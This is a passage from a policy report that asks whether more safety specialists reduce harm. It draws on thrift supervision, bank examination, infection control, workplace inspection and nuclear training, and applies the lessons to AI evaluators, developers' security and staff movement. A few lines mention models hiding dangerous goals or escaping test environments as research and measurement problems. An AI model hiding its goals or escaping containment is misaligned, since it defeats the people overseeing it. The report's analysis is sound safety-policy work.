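|---|---|---|
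| The district and all other districts | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| The district and the neighbouring Atlanta district | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| The district's thrifts and similar thrifts elsewhere, matched one to one | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| The district and five other oil-producing states | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Arkansas and Missouri | 9.1 | 5.0 |

Arkansas and Missouri are a useful comparison because they are close together and neither depended much on oil, but only Arkansas lost its supervisors. The adjusted estimate for this pair is imprecise (the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 points), but it is hard to attribute to oil. Removing Texas thrifts barely changed the overall estimates, so Texas doesn't account for the overall result.

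Kandrac and Schlusche also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Commercial banks in the district served the same local economy as the thrifts, but other agencies supervised them. For each thrift, the researchers selected the two commercial banks in the same district and the same kind of area, metropolitan or not, that were most similar in size, capital, deposits and home lending. These banks showed no significant increase in risky property lending after the move.

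This makes it unlikely that a local boom was tempting every lender. Thrifts might still have been more easily tempted than commercial banks because they were newer to this kind of lending. Comparing them with thrifts in other oil-producing states helps test this, since those thrifts had the same new freedoms and a similar dependence on oil. That comparison gives the smallest unadjusted estimate in the table, and its adjusted estimate is only weakly significant, so oil may explain some of the 5-point rise but probably not all of it.

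Weak and strong thrifts increased their risks by about the same amount. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that some hidden shock had left the district's thrifts close to failure. The owners of a nearly insolvent thrift have little left to lose and may gamble on risky loans, so after such a shock the weakest thrifts should have increased their risks most.

The study still rests on one event in one district. Its calculations treat each county as a separate piece of evidence, although all the affected counties lost the same supervisors at the same time. The uncertainty is therefore greater than the reported margins of error. Anything else that changed for this district's thrifts in late 1983 could also have affected the results.

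### The emergency deployment of 1986

At the start of 1986, the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from ten other districts for six weeks. San Francisco's supervisors did not go because California's thrifts had growing problems of their own.

The number of examinations more than tripled from 1985. Many thrifts had gone two or three years without a full examination. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and staff referred more than 500 possible crimes to the Department of Justice.

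The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived, even though they knew little about the individual thrifts. This supports the view that the loss of supervisors had caused the risk-taking. But oil prices and property values in the oil states were falling at around the same time, which would have made new property loans less attractive anyway. The staff also arrived too late to prevent the loans thrifts had already made.

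The deployment supports the argument for training people before a crisis. The district's own recruitment hadn't restored normal oversight in two years, but the national board could send experienced people within weeks because other districts already employed them.

Training more supervisors before 1983 probably wouldn't have prevented the original problem, though. The district lost its staff because of a rushed move and poor relocation packages, then struggled to replace them during government staff cuts. Keeping the 37 people who left, by offering them enough money to relocate, would have been much quicker than training their replacements.

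### How many thrifts failed because of it?

Kandrac and Schlusche used thrifts in other districts to estimate how much each kind of risky investment, and the low-quality capital, raised the odds of failure by 1990. They then applied those figures to the extra risks that the district's thrifts had taken, and estimated that these risks raised the chance of failure by about 5 percentage points. The failure rate elsewhere was 26%.

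In the 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated from this that about 24 extra failures cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion (more than $10 billion in 2018 money). They call their method naive, and two simple checks suggest the total may be too high.

Five per cent of the 170 federally chartered thrifts is only eight or nine failures. The effect would have to apply to nearly all of the district's 500 or so thrifts to produce 24, including the state-chartered ones that the main analysis left out. The estimated cost is also $225 million per failure, although the average federally chartered thrift in the district had only $126 million in assets at the end of 1982. The estimate assumes that the extra failures were as expensive as the district's average failure, but a few very large failures may have inflated that average. At the same average cost, eight or nine failures would total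 about $1.9 billion.

The calculation also leaves out the extra money lost by thrifts that would have failed under any supervisor but stayed open longer because oversight was weak. A year before they failed, failed thrifts in the district had about three times the odds of being below the minimum capital requirement compared with failed thrifts elsewhere. Their failures also cost the insurance fund about 30 percentage points more of their assets, after adjusting for other differences. Failed commercial banks in the district were not clearly more expensive than those elsewhere.

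The evidence on costs is weaker than the evidence on lending because too few thrifts failed before 1983 to compare the district's failures before and after the move.

### Adding supervision to an office that already works

The Little Rock experiment shows what can happen when an office loses nearly all its supervisors. Adding a few people to a fully staffed office could have a much smaller effect. Thrifts in the early 1980s were also unusually tempted to take risks, because they had little capital, insured deposits and new freedom to do so.

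Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied smaller differences in attention. Supervisors spend more time on large and risky banks, so comparing hours with risk would be misleading. The researchers instead used the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts. Its staff spend more time on the largest banks in each district than size and complexity alone would explain. A bank that ranks third by size in a district with few large banks may therefore get more attention than a nearly identical bank that ranks tenth elsewhere.

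The share of bad loans was 15% to 25% lower at banks near the top of their district than at similar banks that ranked lower in theirs. In a 2019 draft, Hirtle and colleagues estimated that 20% more supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% reduction in the volatility of a bank's earnings. This improved banks' safety about as much as raising their capital by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The closely supervised banks didn't grow significantly more slowly or make less profit.

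This is better evidence than the Little Rock experiment for deciding whether to add staff to a working supervisor. But banks weren't randomly assigned to rank near the top of their district, and those that did might differ from other banks in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much competition they faced. The researchers also couldn't see how good the supervisors were or which of their actions helped.

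### Strictness matters too

Supervisors can also change what banks do by being stricter, even if there are no more of them. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that supervisors' ratings predicted well which banks would fail within a year. Examinations also led troubled banks to correct their accounts, and those corrections explained up to half of the fall in failing banks' reported capital in the five years before they failed.

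The researchers used another accident of organisation to measure the effect of strictness. Federal and state agencies take turns leading the examinations of some banks, and federal examiners tend to give lower ratings than state examiners do to banks in the same financial condition. Some banks happened to be due for a federal examination as the 2008 financial crisis began. At the height of the crisis, busy supervisors concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so an early difference in strictness had lasting effects.

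Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, close to the average failure rate of 3.4%. This is compatible with the Little Rock result, where less supervision led to more failures, since a modern American bank usually fails because a supervisor decides to close it. Strict supervisors closed weak banks about a year sooner, and those banks cost the insurance fund less relative to their assets.

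The number of bank failures alone is a poor measure of supervision, just as the number of recorded breaches is a poor measure of a security team.

The downside of stricter supervision was that banks lent less in every category, including types of loan that rarely went bad during the crisis. Hirtle and colleagues found no such drop in lending when banks received extra attention, perhaps because they mostly studied ordinary periods or because more attention doesn't necessarily mean a lower rating.

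Federal Reserve staff wrote or co-wrote all of these studies of supervision. They have access to confidential records that outsiders can't easily check, although the main results from Little Rock come from the thrifts' own financial reports.

### When risk managers had more standing

Government supervisors can act against a bank's wishes, but a bank's own risk managers depend on its executives. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether giving risk managers more standing made a difference. They built an index for the 74 largest publicly listed American bank groups that recorded whether each group had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The index also covered the banking experience of the directors on the board's risk committee and how often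 the committee met.

Groups that scored highly in 2006 held fewer of the risky mortgage investments at the centre of the financial crisis that followed, and a smaller share of their loans went bad in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli published the final version in *The Journal of Finance* in 2013. In its data, which covered 1995 to 2010, groups with higher scores were also less exposed to extreme losses and earned higher returns on their assets.

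Cautious banks might both respect their risk managers and avoid dangerous investments, in which case neither would cause the other. The researchers partly addressed this by following the same groups over time, and found that when a group's index rose, its risk tended to fall the following year. This rules out permanent differences between banks as the explanation, but a new chief executive could still have promoted the risk officer and cut risk for the same reason. The researchers tried to adjust for such changes using each group's past risk and other characteristics, but this is less convincing than an event like the move to Dallas.

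The index measures risk managers' standing, not their number, so it can't show that the number doesn't matter. Higher pay may also attract a more capable person, so some of the benefit could come from skill rather than authority. Still, the study is good evidence that employers should consider the rank of their specialists as well as their number.

Closer supervision may also make a bank's executives pay more attention to its risk managers. Hirtle and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. If they are right, a few government examiners could make a much larger number of company specialists more effective.

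### Rules, access and powers in AI

Thrift supervisors had clear rules to enforce, regular access to the companies, and legal powers. AI evaluators have some of these advantages, depending on whom they work for.

The rules for AI are less precise than the rules for thrifts were. A thrift needed capital worth at least 3% of its assets and could hold no more than 40% of its assets in commercial property loans. The EU's AI Act imposes duties but sets no comparable number for how safe a model must be, and the new US state laws mostly hold developers to their own safety frameworks.

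Outside evaluators sometimes get very good access to AI companies, as METR did at Anthropic, but usually because the company agreed, whereas a thrift couldn't refuse an examination. The company can also redact what the evaluators publish. The thrifts' misleading capital figures show the risk of relying on a company's own account of its safety, which may improve while its actual safety gets worse.

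AI evaluators differ from bank examiners most in their legal powers. A private evaluator can publish a warning or turn down further work, but it can't stop a release. An evaluator inside a company has only the authority that managers allow. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in 2026, but evaluators don't have that power.

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to a bank supervisor. Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act allow the Commission to evaluate a model itself and to ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

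The Little Rock experiment therefore applies best to the AI Office and similar authorities. If such an office has rules and powers but too few capable staff, developers may take more risks than they would under proper supervision. The experiment is much weaker evidence about evaluators without legal powers, because the thrift supervisors had such powers throughout and the results can't show what they would have achieved by persuasion alone.

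AI supervisors would also need to act earlier than bank supervisors, often before anyone could measure the damage. Risky property loans took years to bankrupt a thrift, so a supervisor who arrived late could still limit the losses. But nobody can recover model weights once a thief has copied them, and a dangerous model could cause harm soon after its release.

An AI authority can be small because it has few developers to supervise, but a small team can quickly stop functioning if a developer hires away its best members or the government moves its office. Paying experienced examiners enough to stay may therefore reduce risk more than training new ones.

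## What infection control, workplace inspection and nuclear power show

Hospitals, workplace safety agencies and nuclear plants have relied on specialists for decades and, like bank supervision, offer evidence on whether specialists reduce harm. The evidence from hospitals and workplaces includes counts of infections and injuries. The nuclear industry reformed its training most thoroughly, but nobody appears to have isolated the effect of the training.

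### One nurse for every 250 beds

In the mid-1970s, patients caught about 2 million infections a year in American hospitals. Many hospitals had set up programmes to find and prevent infections, but the evidence that these worked was mostly anecdotal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, therefore ran the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC). "Nosocomial" means caught in hospital.

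*Progress report on the evaluation of the efficacy of infection surveillance* (1981) sorted hospitals into 16 groups by how actively they looked for infections and tried to control them. It then estimated infection rates among 339,044 patients admitted to 338 hospitals in 1970 or 1975–76. About half of the hospitals had an established programme.

Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985) reported the main results in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections*. Effective programmes combined organised surveillance and control, a trained infection control physician, one infection control nurse per 250 beds, and a system for telling surgeons their infection rates. Between 1970 and the mid-1970s, infection rates fell by 32% at hospitals with such a programme and rose by 18% at hospitals without an effective one.

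SENIC's researchers reviewed patients' records themselves, so a hospital couldn't look safer just because nobody there was counting infections. Undercounting of this kind undermines most research on data breaches.

The study relied on retrospective reviews of records and was not a controlled trial, as Burke (2003) points out in *Surveillance, Reporting, Automation, and Interventional Epidemiology*, although CDC's *Public Health Focus* calls it the only controlled study of these programmes. Hospitals chose whether to build a strong programme, and those that did may have been better run in other ways. Haley and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of the hospitals and their patients, but good management is hard to measure.

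The 32% is also partly an extrapolation. Only 0.2% of American hospitals had programmes that were effective against all four main types of infection. In a simple random sample of 338, that would be one hospital at most. The researchers can have observed very few such hospitals, so they must have relied largely on separate estimates for each type of infection.

The study also does not show what the nurse contributed alone. The well-known ratio of one nurse per 250 beds was one part of a package of measures, and the parts that mattered differed between types of infection.

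### Compulsory programmes with parts missing

In 1976 the main body that accredits American hospitals began to require an infection control programme. Dixon's history *Control of Health-Care–Associated Infections, 1961–2011*, published by CDC, credits SENIC with this, but SENIC's main results came nine years later.

Virtually every hospital had an infection control programme by the early 1990s, but the early gains were small. *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) estimated that hospitals nationwide were preventing only 9% of infections, up from 6%, when the best programmes could have prevented 32%. Many hospitals had increased their activity but still lacked something essential, such as enough nurses or a trained physician. The share of hospitals that gave individual surgeons their own infection rates fell from 19% to 13%.

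Better programmes would have paid for themselves. CDC estimated that infection control programmes at all US hospitals cost $243 million a year in 1985 dollars and that infections cost about $4 billion, so preventing 6% of infections would cover the cost of the programmes. Preventing 32% would have saved about $1.3 billion. Hospitals bore little of the cost of infections until late 1983, when Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying a fixed price per case, so the estimates can't show how hospitals responded after that change.

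The new specialists were mostly existing staff, such as nurses and laboratory workers, who learned on the job. Many of the pioneers either took a week-long CDC course or learned from someone who had. This is the best precedent in these fields for retraining experienced people quickly. But Dixon also says that few of them knew how to investigate a problem, so they often relied on guidelines with little evidence behind them.

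### How the ratio lost its authority

Hospitals now treat sicker patients with more complicated procedures, and professional bodies have moved away from the old ratio of one infection control specialist per 250 beds. The World Health Organization (WHO) kept that ratio as a minimum, but *Core components for effective infection prevention and control programmes* (Storr, Twyman and colleagues, 2017) reports a strong opinion on the WHO's expert panel that one per 100 would be better. The panel strongly recommended having a dedicated team, though it rated the evidence for this as very low quality.

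*Performance Improvement in Healthcare Facility Measles Management* (Reese and Crapanzano-Sigafoos, 2026) reports that American recommendations now range from one infection control specialist per 100 beds to one per 69. A 500-bed hospital would need two specialists under the SENIC ratio and seven under the one-per-69 ratio. A health system arrived at the one-per-69 figure by counting the work its specialists had to do, not by finding the staffing level at which infections stopped falling. The *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper* (Talbot, Baliga and colleagues, 2025) rejects bed numbers as the only measure of staffing, because a transplant ward creates more work than an ordinary ward of the same size.

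CIDRAP's *Understaffed hospitals have higher rates of infection* describes a study that assessed 390 hospitals with a staffing calculator from the infection control practitioners' own association. The calculator classed 79% as understaffed, although the median hospital had one specialist per 121 beds, about twice the level recommended in SENIC. The size of the shortage depends on who sets the standard, as it does with the cybersecurity workforce gap.

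Understaffed hospitals in that study had more of several kinds of infection. The association's president called the link "undeniable", but much of the difference could come from the patients that large hospitals treat. Almost 90% of hospitals with more than 100 beds counted as understaffed, while 55% of the smaller ones had more staff than expected, and large hospitals tend to take the most difficult cases.

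Portuguese data show that comparing hospitals by their infection control staffing can mislead. *Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence* (Malheiro, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) found that surgical departments had more wound infections in hospitals with more infection control staff, while medical departments had fewer catheter infections in hospitals with the most infection control nurses. The surgical result may arise because specialists find infections that others miss, or because hospitals with bad infection records hired more specialists, and probably not because specialists cause infections.

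The randomised trials so far are too small and too weak to settle whether infection control teams reduce infections. *Effectiveness of Infection Control Teams in Reducing Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Thandar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) found nine trials, all at high risk of bias, and could combine only three to estimate the effect on infections. In those three, infection control teams were associated with 35% fewer infected patients, close to SENIC's figure, but the margin of error ran from a 55% reduction to a 7% increase. There was somewhat better evidence that teams with a contact nurse on each ward got other nurses to follow the rules more often.

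In September 2016, South Korea's national insurer began reimbursing infection control costs for hospitals that assigned enough doctors and full-time nurses to the work. *Impact of national policy on hand hygiene promotion activities in hospitals* reports that the median number of beds per infection control specialist fell from 289 in 2015 to 178 in 2017, so hospitals could evidently find the staff once somebody paid for them.

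*The impact of infection control cost reimbursement policy* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) reports that compliance with a set of precautions for inserting catheters rose from 36% to 78% at one 750-bed Korean hospital. Bloodstream infections fell more than twice as fast as before, although the margins of error for the two trends overlap considerably. These results are encouraging, but one hospital with no comparison group can't show what the policy did nationally.

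### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency hadn't chosen. The two workplaces in each pair were in the same industry and region, and as close as possible in size.

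In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The average claim therefore cost about 18% less, perhaps because inspections prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or closed more often.

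Inspectors often make firms keep better injury logs, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. Reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after the government fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. Levine and colleagues used insurance claims instead of these logs, because inspections don't affect how firms record claims.

The agency selected firms for inspection at random, but the study's comparison was not fully random. The researchers never saw the list from which the agency drew names, so they chose control firms themselves from those without a recent inspection. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. For these reasons the US Department of Labor classed the study as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence as moderate. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections,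 which makes a large bias less likely.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later studied federal inspections, some of which the government allocated randomly, and got a very similar result. It found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

Both studies measure enforcement by comparing workplaces visited by someone with legal powers to workplaces that weren't visited. Neither tests whether a better-trained inspector prevents more injuries. Levine suggests that firms may improve because they have to fix a violation, because the inspector tells them something useful, or because the visit makes them think about safety. An adviser with no power to punish could also give useful information and make firms think about safety, but the California results don't show how much these two effects contributed.

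Reviews disagree about how well penalties work. A review by Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) found that inspections that ended in penalties reduced injuries and worked much better than the mere possibility of an inspection, according to EHS Today's *Study* (2016). But *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, another review, found the effect of fines uncertain and the evidence on inspections poor.

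More inspectors would probably still prevent more injuries, since they could visit more workplaces. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) reports that the federal agency and its state partners can visit fewer than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces they cover. But Johnson and colleagues estimate that choosing workplaces better could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. At best, better targeting would achieve as much as doubling the number of inspectors, with no need to train more.

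### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the system contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

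The operators' training had taught them to avoid overfilling the system but hadn't prepared them for a leak that looked like this. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson on to them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the training, the confusing procedures and the badly designed control room.

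Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate their plants and raise standards. INPO later began accrediting the plants' training. To qualify, a plant must identify what each job requires, set learning objectives, teach to them and test the trainees. It must then check how the trainees perform at work and revise the course if necessary. Few of the government cybersecurity programmes that GAO audited had taken that last step. The nuclear regulator also came to require practice on simulators that reproduced the plant's own control room.

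Unplanned shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer over the next two decades, as one would expect if operators had improved. But plants also installed instruments that showed whether such valves were really open, and wrote emergency procedures that operators could follow before they knew the cause of a fault. The regulator tightened its rules. INPO circulated lessons from other plants and rated each plant's performance. Chief executives saw how their plants compared with others, and poor ratings could raise a plant's insurance costs.

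All American nuclear plants went through these changes at around the same time, so there is no untrained group for comparison. Meltdowns are too rare to show whether training worked, and shutdowns are an imperfect substitute because more reliable pumps prevent them, as well as better operators.

Accredited training didn't prevent two later failures. In 1987 the regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that its licensed operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The regulator had wanted an inspection by an earlier date, but the owner had persuaded it to let the plant run for several weeks beyond that. Better-trained operators would have made little difference to that decision.

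### Four conditions compared

The table compares the three professions on conditions that plausibly determine whether specialists can reduce harm.

| Condition | Infection control | Workplace inspection | Nuclear operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people understand the hazard? | Broadly, although each outbreak needed investigation | Yes, for most injuries | The physics, yes, but not how operators would misread a fault |
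| Were there proven measures? | Few at first, strong ones later | Safety rules that worked on average | Plausible ones that nobody tested separately |
| Could anyone count the results? | Yes, by reviewing patients' records | Yes, through insurance claims | Only for minor events such as shutdowns |
| Could the specialist compel action? | Rarely | Yes, with legal penalties | Operators could shut down a reactor, but INPO relied mostly on pressure |

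In infection control, proven measures seem to matter most. Dixon describes two projects from 2005–06 in which many intensive care units together adopted a few simple precautions for inserting catheters. Bloodstream infections fell by about 65% in each project. This was twice the reduction SENIC estimated for a full programme, but it covered only one type of infection. A specialist who knows that a precaution works can achieve a lot by getting colleagues to use it every time.

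Infection control also shows that specialists can sometimes be effective without formal power. A nurse couldn't order a surgeon to operate differently, but could show the surgeon how many patients had developed infections. This presumably works because surgeons want their patients to recover and can wash their hands more carefully without cancelling the operation.

Three professions are too few to prove that these conditions are necessary, and in each one several things changed together. Still, a funder can judge a kind of AI work better by checking whether it meets these conditions than by counting its vacancies.

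### Which answers carry over to AI

Ordinary security at AI companies is most like infection control. The measures are well known, and the difficulty, as in hospitals, is getting everyone to apply them all the time. Retrained engineers could probably help fairly quickly, as retrained nurses did. The comparison fails for theft by a leading state agency, which, unlike bacteria, would study a company's defences and look for a way round them.

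Research into whether a model has dangerous goals meets far fewer of the conditions. Researchers disagree about how the hazard would arise, and they have no measure as dependable as the catheter precautions. This work resembles infection control in 1965, when CDC began using eight community hospitals to work out how to identify and control infections. That task required a few capable investigators with access to hospitals. Thousands of nurses would have had few established methods to apply, and a large AI safety workforce would have the same problem today.

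Counting results will be difficult but possible, because researchers could count events much smaller than a catastrophe, such as intruders gaining access to a developer's systems or models escaping a test environment. Like the factory injury logs, these counts could mislead. New laws that require developers to report incidents will probably raise the recorded number even if AI companies become safer. To correct for this, outsiders could apply one definition to every company's records, as in SENIC. Such a study would work better among the thousands of companies that use AI than among the few frontier developers.

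The inspection results, like those from bank supervision, apply best to government examiners with legal powers. Even then, a workplace agency can use another inspector to reach firms it has never visited, but a small AI authority could visit every frontier developer. Extra examiners would instead let it look more deeply at each one, which the California study didn't test. Outside evaluators without legal powers are in a position closer to INPO's at Peach Bottom.

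Safety staff inside AI companies may be able to rely on persuasion, as infection control nurses did, when the fix is cheap, but probably not when it means delaying a launch. A nuclear operator on shift can shut down the reactor without waiting for the owner to agree that the shutdown is worth the lost electricity. AI developers who want similar protection should decide in advance which test results stop a release and who can act on them, then train those people to do so.

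The history of the 250-bed ratio is also a reason not to set a quota of safety staff per AI engineer. Hospitals had infection rates to compare when they chose a ratio, and experts still abandoned it as the work changed. An AI quota would have no comparable data to support it, and a company could meet it by hiring people without giving them important work.

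## Whether safer organisations add up to a safer system

One developer can become much safer without making everyone else much safer. How much others benefit depends on how that developer's efforts combine with those of other organisations.

Economists treat this as a question about *public goods*, which benefit everyone, including people who don't contribute to them. They traditionally assumed that only the sum of all contributions counts. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) also considered cases where only the largest or only the smallest contribution counts.

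### When the total, the best or the weakest effort counts

Anderson and Moore explain the difference using the example of a medieval city. In a war of attrition, the city's safety depends on the combined efforts of all its citizens. If two champions fight to settle the dispute, it depends on the city's best knight. In a siege where each family guards its own stretch of wall, it depends on the laziest family.

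Repairing flaws in widely used open-source software depends mostly on total effort. Ten more engineers can help wherever they work, and everyone who uses the software benefits.

Finding a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its goals depends more on how good the best effort is. Once one team succeeds, others can copy its method and the second-best method adds little, so a few excellent researchers may achieve more than hundreds of average ones. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of a breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended).

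Protecting model weights is a weakest-link problem, because a thief who wants a powerful model needs only one developer's security to fail. Adopting a new safety method is also a weakest-link problem, even if discovering it was not. If two developers adopt a way to control dangerous models and a third doesn't, the third developer's model is still dangerous.

Hirshleifer's theory predicts that *free riding*, or relying on other people's contributions, is worst when the outcome depends on the best effort and mildest when it depends on the weakest. In a siege, a family that neglects its wall can't expect its neighbours to make up for it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in tests with volunteers.

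This supports public funding for research that every developer could use. It is less relevant to security, because a family in a besieged city suffers if its wall fails, whereas much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the developer. In the model in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004), the safety of a weakest-link system depends on the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs. Adding participants makes such a system less reliable but makes a total-effort system more reliable.

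Anderson and Moore use Varian's model to suggest that software companies hire more testers and fewer, more competent programmers. One careless programmer can introduce a serious flaw, but every extra tester may catch one. So even within one company, adding people helps more in some jobs than in others.

### Three developers and a thief

Suppose three developers each run a 10% risk of losing their model weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, meaning that a theft at one developer makes a theft at another no more or less likely, the chance of at least one theft is:

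1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃)

Here each *p* is one developer's risk.

| Scenario (invented figures) | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27.1% |
| Specialists halve the risk at A | 5% | 10% | 10% | 23.1% |
| Specialists halve the risk at all three | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Specialists move from C to A | 5% | 10% | 15% | 27.3% |

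Halving the risk at one developer lowers the overall risk by only about four percentage points, because the other two are as vulnerable as before. Moving specialists from C to A does not lower the overall risk, although A could truthfully report that it had halved its own.

A move can help if the specialists prevent more harm in their new job than in their old one. Suppose the three developers' risks of theft are 5%, 10% and 30%, so the chance of at least one theft is 40.2%. If a few specialists move from the safest developer to the weakest, the safest developer's risk might rise to 6% while the weakest developer's falls to 20%. The chance of at least one theft would then fall to 32.3%.

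New developers can also cancel out progress. If the number of developers doubles from three to six while each developer's risk of theft falls from 10% to 5%, the chance of at least one theft falls only from 27.1% to 26.5%.

Improving security at only one developer may reduce the overall risk less than the table suggests, because the table's figures don't account for attackers reacting. A state that would accept any frontier model could study all three developers and attack only the least secure. The overall risk would then equal the highest of the three risks. Halving the risk at A would leave the overall risk at 10%, and moving specialists from C to A would raise it to 15%.

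Baksy and Caratelli include this kind of choice in an economic model of cyberattacks on ordinary companies. In their model, attackers weigh the larger reward from a big company against its stronger defences, so mid-sized companies suffer most. They cite incident data, mostly about American companies, in which the share of attacks on companies with 101 to 1,000 employees rose from about 16% in 2010 to nearly 36% in 2022. Security professionals reported these incidents voluntarily, so some of the rise may reflect changes in who reported.

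### When everyone depends on the same supplier

Developers' risks are unlikely to be fully independent, since they may use the same cloud services, chips, software or contractors. Suppose each developer's total risk is still 10%, but a shared supplier has a 5% chance of a failure that exposes all three developers, and each developer also has a 5.3% risk of its own.

| Scenario (invented figures) | At least one developer loses its weights | All three do |
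|---|---|---|
| No shared supplier | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Shared supplier | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| Shared supplier, and one developer halves its own part of the risk | 17.0% | 5.0% |
| Shared supplier halves its risk | 17.1% | 2.5% |

When the three developers share a supplier, more of the thefts happen together. This lowers the chance of at least one theft, but makes a theft from all three developers about 50 times as likely.

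Which column matters more depends on the harm. A terrorist group may need only one stolen model to carry out a biological attack, so the first column is the better guide to that risk. A payments system can probably cope with one failed bank but not with many failing on the same day, so if the table described banks, the second column would matter more. Specialists at the supplier would then be far more valuable than specialists at any single bank, even though the two groups do about equally well on the first column.

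An attack on one organisation can also harm others. Baksy and Caratelli cite a natural experiment in which cyber incidents spread through financial networks, raising borrowing costs and weakening the finances of firms that were not themselves attacked. Better security staff at those firms would not have stopped the original incidents.

The same reasoning applies to layers of protection around a single model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that combining safety techniques helps only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour, together they miss 0.1% when their failures are independent, but still 10% when they all miss the same behaviour.

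Specialists who learned the same methods from the same few teachers could share blind spots. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute and became its chief scientist, thinks safety teams inside AI companies already try too narrow a range of strategies. In *Reflections on AISI*, he partly blames "groupthink". So a programme that trains people in neglected methods may add more than a larger one that teaches the methods developers already use.

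### Specialists who change employers

An engineer can guard only one company's servers at a time, but any number of companies can use a method a researcher publishes. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish specialised talent, which is limited, from the knowledge it produces, which others can share. A move therefore harms the system most when the person who leaves was protecting something, and less when they were doing research they would publish anyway.

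AI companies compete hard for staff. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026), which uses figures from the British data company Zeki Data, describes rivals luring DeepMind's researchers with large cash offers. According to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*, those figures show that in mid-2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic hired 22 for each one it lost.

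Those figures cover all kinds of AI research and engineering, so they can't show how many safety specialists moved. Brandom (2026) reported in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* that Anthropic was drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI. Such moves could help if the researchers make discoveries sooner in a stronger team and then publish them, but the moves could also leave OpenAI's models less safe.

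The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) reports that most American AI security talent works outside government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, while the government's expert teams are usually small and overstretched.

The US centre that tests AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each specialist cost $400,000 a year including equipment (an invented figure), the whole budget would pay for 25, and training another thousand evaluators wouldn't let the centre hire any more.

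Politics has caused some of the staff departures from the centre, so they aren't evidence that AI companies poached its staff. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His replacement resigned within months. A year earlier, Lawfare had described a reported decision to fire all probationary employees at the centre's parent institute.

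People also move from companies into government, as Burns and Paul Christiano did. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the centre's safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also recruits from AI companies, has over 100 technical staff. A government that offers interesting work and reasonable pay can evidently compete for some people.

Large firms plausibly poach security specialists from smaller ones, but this is poorly documented. It could matter because, in Baksy and Caratelli's model, attackers look for companies that are worth robbing and badly defended. A large bank that hires a regional rival's only security engineer improves its own defences but makes the rival an easier target.

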